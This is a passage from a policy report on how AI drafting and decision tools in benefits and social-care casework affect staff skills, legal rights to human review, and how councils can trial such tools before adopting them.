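The best-known evidence of skill loss through disuse comes from colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors detect growths during the examination. A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations.

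The study was observational, so the fall may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in the first three months will tend to have a lower one afterwards.

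Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
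| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their results did not differ significantly from those at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients, so there was no clear sign that they had gained or lost skill from using it. This result is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, and the margin of error makes a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

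Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided results fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the tool is withdrawn. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI assistance, so the Polish doctors may still have known what to look for but searched the screen differently.

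Caseworkers are in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors, because agencies that adopt these tools intend to keep them. The obvious remedy, regular practice without AI, may not be enough to prevent skill loss. The Polish doctors still did about 34 examinations each without AI in those three months, and if the fall in their detection rate was real, that practice did not prevent it.

### What beginners learn with AI

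Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with about a thousand secondary school students, some of whom practised maths with a GPT-4 chatbot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that these students did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model, set up to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), this kind of help can prevent losses but has not yet produced better unaided results than practice without AI.

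Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something new for work, whose situation is closer to a trainee official's. They had 52 software developers complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs.

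Scores varied widely with how the developers used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations, or made sure they understood the code it had written, averaged between 65 and 86 percent, depending on their approach. Those who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged between 24 and 39 percent. Only a handful of people used each approach, so the exact averages are unreliable.

Even a short session with AI can affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let people work on fractions with GPT-5 for about ten minutes, then took it away without warning. In the second, better-designed experiment, the AI users solved 71 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent,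 and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The AI users also gave up more often in the first experiment, but in the second that difference was too small to be sure of. Participants lost no money for wrong answers, so some may have stopped trying.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI scored about 7 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and about 4 points higher a week later, though the later gain is less certain. The few who had AI write their essays handed in much better work than the other students, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than the others'.

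Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found that AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The experiments that found harm are not typical, though they get more attention.

The results are consistent if people learn from the parts of a task they do themselves and a good explanation helps them do those parts. Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they randomly assigned the type of help. In the other three experiments, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

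In the experiment closest to casework, about 100 law students combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to combine the sources did that step 50 to 70 percent better. They also did better at the next step, when everyone analysed the client's problem without AI, a task close to a benefits officer's work of applying rules to a person's circumstances. But this may be because they had better notes to work from, which would not help them with the next client. Everyone then revised with AI, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

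Whether staff learn from AI drafts may depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good.

### How far the findings apply to casework

Finding a polyp is largely a visual skill, and the growth is either there or not, whereas a caseworker deciding whether an old man is safe at home has to weigh conflicting facts, and two good caseworkers may disagree. A hospital can also count the adenomas its doctors find each month. Few agencies have a comparable measure of judgement, so a decline of the same size could go on for years before anyone noticed.

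Programmers get quick feedback because faulty code usually fails when they run it. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to solve them. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets no error message. She may find out months later, if the claimant appeals and someone tells her the result. New caseworkers therefore depend more on a supervisor who reads their reasoning, which a fluent AI draft hides.

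Most of the learning experiments also lasted less than an hour, while a trainee learns over many months from clients and colleagues as well as paperwork. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments such as those on fractions and programming do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. Fan concludes that the evidence does not justify a claim about whole populations in either direction. The finding that people learn little from work they hand over probably applies to casework, but the percentages from the experiments do not.

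### The case for letting the tool do it

AI can also spread skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15 percent more issues on average. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), which reviews an early version of the study, reports that newer and less skilled agents gained most, the most skilled gained little, and fewer agents left their jobs. *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the assistant passed successful agents' methods on to beginners because the developers had trained it on those agents' conversations. These findings are a strong argument for using such tools in a benefits office with high turnover and hardly anyone left to teach newcomers.

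It applies best where the AI's suggestions are reliable. Kenyan entrepreneurs who got open-ended business advice from GPT-4 had to decide what to act on, and the weaker businesses did worse with the advice than without it. The Los Angeles caseworkers who tested a simulated chatbot also struggled to tell its good advice from its bad. An assistant that learns from experts also needs a supply of experts, because when benefit rules change, somebody has to do good work on the first cases before software can copy it.

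AI drafting can also help people do the work who would otherwise be kept out by the paperwork. A caseworker with dyslexia may judge cases very well but dread writing them up. Another may interview families in their own language but write official English slowly. One user in the Department for Work and Pensions trial said that Copilot helped with the effects of ADHD. An unaided writing test doesn't measure how well these staff judge cases, and an agency that insists on one could lose good people. They could instead show their reasoning by explaining a case aloud.

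Some skills can also be allowed to lapse. Few people would want officials to work out benefits with pencil and paper again, and keeping up that skill would take time away from claimants. One way to decide which skills to keep is to ask whether anyone needs them to notice when the machine is wrong. For example, the officials who objected to Robodebt needed to know why a yearly average was the wrong figure to use, but they did not need to be good at division.

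### Fewer places to learn

Beginners can learn the work only if someone hires them. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) summarises research on American payroll data. In that data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell by about 16 percent relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while older workers saw no such fall. The Center also cites a British study in which companies that used AI hired fewer junior staff.

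It is unclear whether governments are doing the same. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that government and public sector job advertisements fell by 17.7 percent in 2024 and another 7.5 percent in 2025, about 24 percent in all. Those figures cover jobs at every level, and tight budgets alone could explain the declines.

There seems to be very little direct evidence from public bodies about how AI affects their staff's skills. The OECD calls research on the public sector workforce limited, and none of the social security institutions it interviewed had analysed in a structured way which skills they would need for AI. OECD's *Building an AI-ready public workforce* describes worries about worse jobs or replacement as "currently speculative". Nobody has shown such harm, but few agencies are looking for it. The training the report describes mostly teaches people to use AI, as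 in the one-hour online module at France's health insurance fund. No agency appears to have published a test of how well its caseworkers judge cases unaided, before and after it introduced AI.

Agencies could easily lose their training posts without deciding to. If they cut staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Dutch agencies may have to, they stop taking in beginners. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* argues that senior staff may also stop delegating to juniors if AI does the work better. A senior official who can get a usable draft from AI in a minute has little reason to wait two days for a trainee's.

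Trainees may ask for less help, too. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 junior software developers. Almost all had stopped asking senior colleagues how to do particular things, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about their organisation's own conventions and business rules. Senior staff may welcome fewer basic questions, but those questions also show them what a junior has misunderstood. An LSE article, based partly on discussions with Bank of England staff, argues more broadly that the work organisations now automate had been building their staff's abilities unnoticed.

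### A trainee's first year

Suppose a trainee joins an office that decides claims for disability benefit. She writes ten decision letters a week for 45 weeks, and in each she sets out the facts, applies the rule and gives reasons. A letter takes her 40 minutes without AI and 15 minutes if she checks and corrects an AI draft, so the drafts save her about 188 hours over the year. The table shows what practice she loses and what could replace it.

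| Stage | Without AI drafting | With AI drafting | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | She reads the whole file to work out which facts matter | She reads the draft first and looks in the file for support | She decides the claim before she opens the draft |
| Spring | She gets stuck on her reasons, and her supervisor sends letters back | The reasons arrive finished, and the supervisor corrects the software's mistakes instead of hers | She writes some letters alone, and the supervisor comments on those |
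| Summer | After a few hundred ordinary claims, she starts to notice unusual ones | She has read many ordinary decisions but made few | The supervisor mixes in drafts with known errors and shows her what she missed |
| Autumn | She explains refusals to claimants in her own words | She defends reasons that she did not work out | She explains the case aloud to a colleague without the letter |

The replacements would use up some of the time saved. If she writes every letter herself for the first 10 weeks, four in ten for the next 15, and two in ten for the last 20, she will write 200 of the 450 letters. At 25 extra minutes each, these take about 83 hours, so the office still saves 104 hours, minus any extra time the supervisor spends. But if the finance ministry has already counted all 188 hours as a saving, she has no time left to practise.

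Leaving the trainee to struggle alone would not be ideal either. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who got only reflective questions as feedback often failed to act on them. Students revised their work more often when the feedback combined such questions with direct instructions. The supervisor should therefore tell the trainee what is wrong with a letter as well as ask her to think again.

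AI could also give a trainee practice that the office could not offer before. In another trial that Fan reports, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation, a very large gain. A trainee could rehearse telling someone that their benefit has stopped, as many times as she needs, before she has to tell a real person. The trial did not involve benefit claimants, so an office would have to check whether the improvement carries over to real calls.

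At the end of the year, a supervisor has to decide whether a trainee is ready to work alone, and the work she has produced with AI is not enough to judge by. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people did worse without AI afterwards than their results with it suggested. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern among maths students, whose results rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones after ChatGPT's release. The supervisor would learn more by giving the trainee half a dozen files without AI drafts, including one in which the usual answer is wrong, and asking her to decide each claim and explain why.

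## Rules and working practices meant to protect judgement and contact

A capable official can do little for a claimant if the agency never lets her look at the case. Legislators have responded by creating rights to human review and duties of oversight, and courts, managers and unions have added rules about caseloads, phone lines and jobs. Hardly anyone has measured whether decisions improve where these legal duties apply. The evidence for some of the working practices is better, though much of it comes from hospitals.

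### When a person counts as deciding

EU data protection law generally bans software from making decisions alone when they seriously affect someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, notes that the law allows only the exceptions it lists, such as explicit consent. A government can also pass a law authorising automated decisions, provided that law includes safeguards. The ban protects judgement of the individual case and gives the claimant a person who is answerable for the result.

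An agency could try to avoid the ban by having an official click "approve", but courts have begun to examine whether such human checks are real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human checks before it shut out certain drivers were little more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that nearly always follows a risk score may be making automated decisions, whatever it calls them. But both cases took years and involved private companies, and few people whose benefit has stopped could bring one.

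The European Commission wants to replace the ban with looser rules. A compromise draft among member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The wider reform was still under negotiation in June 2026, when Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that governments were leaving too much to regulators who already read the law too strictly.

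Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations in Britain to let software make significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so fully automating disability benefit decisions would need a firmer legal basis than automating parking permits.

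These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In every case, the person should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, understand the system's limits, and have authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough. Designing the software doesn't count either, so the Dutch grants agency's system designers would not qualify as the human element.

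This definition can make the safeguards harder to use when an official has reviewed a case only briefly. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human review both determines whether a decision is solely automated and serves as a safeguard when it is. Suppose two women lose a housing payment on the same day. Software alone refused the first woman's claim, so she can demand an explanation and a human review. An official spent forty seconds on the second woman's claim, and the council recorded a human decision. She may still have an ordinary appeal, but to use the new safeguards she would have to show that the official's review was meaningless, and she has no way of knowing how long it took.

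The ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), recognises part of this problem. It notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", which keeps them outside the rules. It also cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84 percent said they checked its output but only 67 percent reported significant checking. The ICO wants agencies to record how a person took part in each decision. Unlike a ticked box, which would help only the council, a record of the time spent, the documents opened and the reasons given would help the second woman.

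Another gap in the draft guidance is that software that only applies a rule set by a person, such as a simple formula, may not count as making a decision. An agency could argue that Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. This looks weak, because the scheme drew a conclusion about what each person owed, but the final guidance would do well to rule out that argument.

When the safeguards apply, the agency must act on a request within a month, though it can take two more months if the case is complex, according to ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). People whose payments have stopped may be unable to pay their rent while they wait, so the right to a review would help more if the agency kept paying until the review ended. The guidance also advises agencies to track how often reviewers change decisions.

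The guidance is meant to inform a statutory code, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November 2026, so British agencies have had their new freedom for most of a year without final advice on its limits. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the wider law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator.

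### Rules that cover advice as well

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids the problem of the 40-second review. It applies to software that makes or supports a decision, even when an officer has the last word, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments first score a system's likely impact on a four-level scale and publish the assessment, whatever the level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

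Outsiders can also examine a system before it goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists academics, civil society groups and labour unions among the possible reviewers. It also lists suppliers, so a department could choose a friendly reviewer. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers only decisions about people's rights and benefits, and it did not require the Canada Revenue Agency to answer phone calls.

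American federal rules likewise apply whether or not an official oversees the result. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The standards include testing, trained human overseers and a route to appeal. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The previous administration's version also told agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable, but the 2025 version dropped this. The rules do not bind the state offices that decide food stamp claims.

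The EU's AI Act will require more from the people who supervise high-risk systems, which include software for judging entitlement to public benefits. A supplier must design the system so that an overseer can understand it, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. The agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties cover most of what human review needs, but the Act sets no minimum time for it.

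The oversight rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that starts using a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unaltered for almost three years before the rules apply. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now must take measures that support such understanding.

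Many tools that shape casework may fall outside the strict rules. The Act exempts software that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A transcription tool that writes up a home visit could well be exempt, even though a manager may refuse care after reading only that write-up.

Delay matters more if agencies do little until the law forces them to act. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials and found that well-established oversight generally existed only where a law required it. Only one of the six knew of a dedicated AI body with formal authority in their organisation.

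### Australia after Robodebt

The royal commission on Robodebt asked for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Australian government accepted this in principle in November 2023, and more than a year later it was still consulting on the design.

A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by the privacy law, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make. Including programs that only help is sensible. But a general sentence in a privacy policy will not tell a man with a debt notice that software averaged his income, and Robodebt's victims needed someone to check the calculation more than they needed a policy to read. These disclosures will probably be more useful to lawyers and journalists than to claimants.

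### A route to a person

A guaranteed route to a human being protects contact more directly than any of these laws. France has one for foreigners applying for residence permits, who often need it. In June 2022 its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the state could require online applications only if it helped people who struggled with them and offered another way to apply when that help failed. The government added these conditions to its rules in 2023 and set up help points in its local offices.

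The guarantee did not work well. In December 2024 the Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman, reported that the online system was causing massive violations of users' rights. People had lost jobs and benefits because their papers expired while they waited. The court had created a right to an alternative but could not control how many officials would staff it.

A useful guarantee should therefore specify how soon people will reach an official and what that official can do for them. A clerk who only reads out the computer's message still fulfils the promise "You can always speak to someone." It is much harder to meet the promise "Within two working days you will speak to someone who can open your file and change the decision" without giving real help. An agency can still miss such a target, as the Canada Revenue Agency has missed its own in almost every recent year. Agencies might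 take the promise more seriously if a missed deadline automatically suspended any debt collection or benefit cut in the case.

### Time to look

The best evidence for a workload limit comes from nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients on most adult wards during the day, and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 that the law did not cover, and reported in 2021 that the odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11 percent where the limits applied, with no such fall elsewhere. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

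The government chose the hospitals, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Casework also lacks an outcome as clear as death within 30 days. But the mechanism is plausible for caseworkers too, since a person with fewer cases has more time to notice what is wrong with each.

Caseload limits in social work have developed more slowly. Connecticut agreed to caseload standards for child protection workers in a 1991 court settlement, after a lawsuit on behalf of children in its care. Federal court supervision lasted until 2022. An agency that announces a limit without a monitor or judge to oversee it will be tempted to drop it in the first difficult year.

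AI creates a new way to exceed the limit without appearing to. If a caseworker used to write 10 decisions a day and now reviews 30 drafts, her caseload has tripled, though her manager may describe the work as lighter. At 12 minutes each, 30 careful reviews take six hours, which leaves less than an hour and a half of a standard British civil service day for everything else. With 50 drafts, she has under nine minutes for each, even if she does nothing else all day.

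A minimum review time for each AI recommendation is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can get around it by leaving the file open while answering emails. A daily cap on reviews is harder to evade. Neither rule proves that reviewers are thinking about the cases, so an agency should also add a few test files with known errors to the queue and count how many of those errors reviewers catch.

### Who gets the saved time

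When a tool saves staff time and nobody has decided how to use that time, it usually goes towards cutting the budget or clearing the backlog. Public services could commit in advance to reserving some of it for the public. For instance, a council whose 120 caseworkers each save two hours a week gains 240 hours. If it promises half of them to home visits, councillors can check whether caseworkers make 80 additional 90-minute visits each week. A promise of "more time for residents" would not commit the council to any visits.

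Otto and Donaghy point out that the British government has no agreed definition of public sector productivity, and that its measures do not properly separate doing the same work for less from doing better work. A department that cuts posts before its software works can record the cut as an efficiency, even if the service gets worse. They argue that in the short run a government can achieve at most two of three goals: lower cost, better quality and undiminished services. They therefore want it to automate before it cuts.

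Two Swedish municipalities show how much automation depends on staff. From 2017, Trelleborg let software decide routine applications for social assistance. The municipality reported needing three caseworkers for this instead of 11, which freed time to help people into work. When Kungsbacka tried to copy the model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers left in protest, according to the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. They may have been wrong about the software, and many claimants would welcome faster payment, but Kungsbacka lost three-quarters of the caseworkers who could have pointed out the software's mistakes.

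Consultation costs little by comparison, and an agreement can give it some force. It could entitle staff to see test results before a purchase, to pause a tool that produces dangerous errors, and to override its advice without a mark on their record. In December 2024, New York State passed a law barring state agencies from using AI in ways that displace their employees. Such protection should make staff more willing to report that a task has become unnecessary. But it harms the public if it keeps people in posts that are no longer needed while another office has a queue. A guarantee of employment, with retraining and a move to that office, would serve both staff and the public better than a guarantee of the same post.

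Union agreements last only as long as the law protects them. In August 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs ended its contracts with most of its unions after a presidential order removed their bargaining rights. Unions can also use agreements to protect habits that benefit only their members, which is one reason to publish the terms.

### Days without the tool

Working regularly without the software is meant to keep staff able to judge a case when the software is wrong or unavailable. Aviation has the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Otto and Donaghy propose something similar for the British civil service, with frontline secondments and senior staff who each train a group of juniors.

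The practice becomes a formality if supervisors pick quiet days and easy files. It works better if the files are chosen at random and someone compares the results with what the software would have produced. The comparison would also reveal errors in the software, which would partly justify the hours spent. The Polish doctors' results make it uncertain whether the practice preserves skill.

### What a public register can reveal

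Since 2024, British government departments have had to publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The records cover tools for scoring benefit claims and choosing whom to investigate for tax. Otto and Donaghy complain that departments had used this reporting standard only 33 times, but their figure was probably out of date, since the ICO counted more than 100 systems by November 2025.

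Published records let a lawyer or journalist ask why a system exists and what it does. They help a claimant less, because she would have to know that a record exists and work out whether the system affected her case. A more useful record would include how many people the tool flagged last year, how many of those flags were wrong, and how the errors varied between groups. The Department for Work and Pensions expects its fraud-detection algorithms to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, and the public could judge that figure better if it also knew how many honest claimants had their payments delayed.

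Stronger rights of access can let the public examine the software itself. A Swedish journalist asked for the source code of Trelleborg's software, and a court ruled that it was a public document. Few people can read code, but one person who can is enough to find a faulty rule. For a language model, the test results would matter more than the code.

### Slower help and biased reviewers

Every safeguard takes time, and the people it protects may be the least able to wait. If an office reviews 1,000 claims at 12 minutes each, it spends 200 hours and delays everybody. But if 800 of those claims are straightforward approvals, software can pay them the same day, and officials can spend 40 hours on the 200 it would refuse. The office will overpay some people as a result, and it has to decide how much overpayment it can tolerate.

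Bias is a more awkward problem, because the Dutch experiments and the Kentucky courts described earlier suggest that reviewers may treat people unequally even when the software does not. Reviewing only refusals limits the damage, since a reviewer can then overturn a refusal but can't make a claimant's position worse, but it doesn't remove the bias. If software wrongly refuses 20 people from each of two groups, and reviewers correct 12 errors in one group and 8 in the other, both groups are better off than with no review, but 8 people in the first group and 12 in the second are still wrongly refused.

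An agency can respond by hiding names and nationality from reviewers where these are irrelevant, and by comparing correction rates across groups each quarter. If reviewers do more harm than good on some simple decisions, the agency should stop using them for those decisions. Removing people from every decision would be a mistake, because software can also be biased, as the Dutch risk model was on nationality, and someone has to be able to notice.

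### A council about to buy

A council with 120 caseworkers in 12 teams is considering a tool that records visits, drafts the assessment and suggests a level of support. The supplier says the tool will save each worker two hours a week. Before signing, the council wants to know what would happen to the people it serves.

The council's first job is to find out where families wait. Hoskins (2025) explains in *An Old Challenge in the New Era* that a service can move only as fast as its tightest bottleneck, so improving any other stage achieves little. If families wait three days for a written assessment and six weeks for a care worker, faster assessments will just lengthen the queue for care workers. The council should time the whole process, including the managers who approve care and the staff who handle complaints.

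The council then needs a comparison group. It can match the teams in pairs by caseload and district, and toss a coin to choose which team in each pair gets the tool first. It measures everything for three months beforehand and for six months with the tool. If the average wait for a decision falls from 30 days to 24 in the teams with the tool, and from 30 to 27 in the others, the tool accounts for about three days of the improvement. Without a comparison group, the council would credit the tool with all six.

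Before the trial begins, the council writes down the measure and the stopping point for each of the four tests. The thresholds below are examples.

| Test | What to measure before and after, in both groups | Result that should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the individual case | Experienced caseworkers from elsewhere decide a random sample of cases again, without knowing which teams had the tool | Serious errors rise by three percentage points more in the teams with the tool |
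| Human contact where it matters | Minutes that workers spend with people, and how long test callers wait for someone who can open the file | Callers wait longer than in the comparison teams, or time with people falls |
| A person who answers for the decision | The worker who signed a refusal explains it to an independent reviewer, with the file but without the AI draft | More than one refusal in ten goes unexplained, and more than in the comparison teams |
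| Skilled and motivated staff | Every worker decides six files unaided at the start and the end, and leavers give their reasons | Unaided results fall relative to the comparison teams, or more staff leave because of the tool |

The sample of cases has to be large. Suppose the true rate of serious errors is 10 percent without the tool and 16 percent with it. If reviewers check 200 cases from each group and the council halts the tool when the gap in error rates reaches five points, it will catch this harmful tool only about six times in ten. With 600 cases from each group, the council can lower the threshold to three points and catch it more than nine times in ten. Either design would wrongly halt a harmless tool about once in 20 trials. The odds are somewhat worse in practice, since cases from one team tend to resemble each other.

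At half an hour a case, checking 1,200 cases takes 600 hours. If the supplier is right, the 60 workers with the tool save about 3,100 hours in six months, so the check takes about a fifth of the time saved. That is reasonable for a tool that may stay in use for years. A small council could share the work with neighbouring councils.

If the tool invents a statement that leads to a refusal of care or an investigation of a family, the council should suspend the tool that day, without waiting for the statistics, and search the other records for similar errors. It should also compare outcomes for men and women and for different ethnic groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

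If the reviewers instead find fewer serious errors in the teams with the tool, and callers get through faster, the comparison teams should get it soon, regardless of how anyone feels about machines in social care. If the tool saves time but nobody spends longer with families, it has worked, but the council needs to be held to its promise about the saved hours.

The contract has to leave the council free to act on all this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their products, so the council should insist that the supplier share the cost of errors, give notice of any change to the model, and allow the council to leave after six months. Someone who did not champion the purchase should decide whether the results have crossed a threshold. The finance director should not count the savings until the trial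 is over, because if the council has already cut the posts, it will not have the staff to do the work without the tool.
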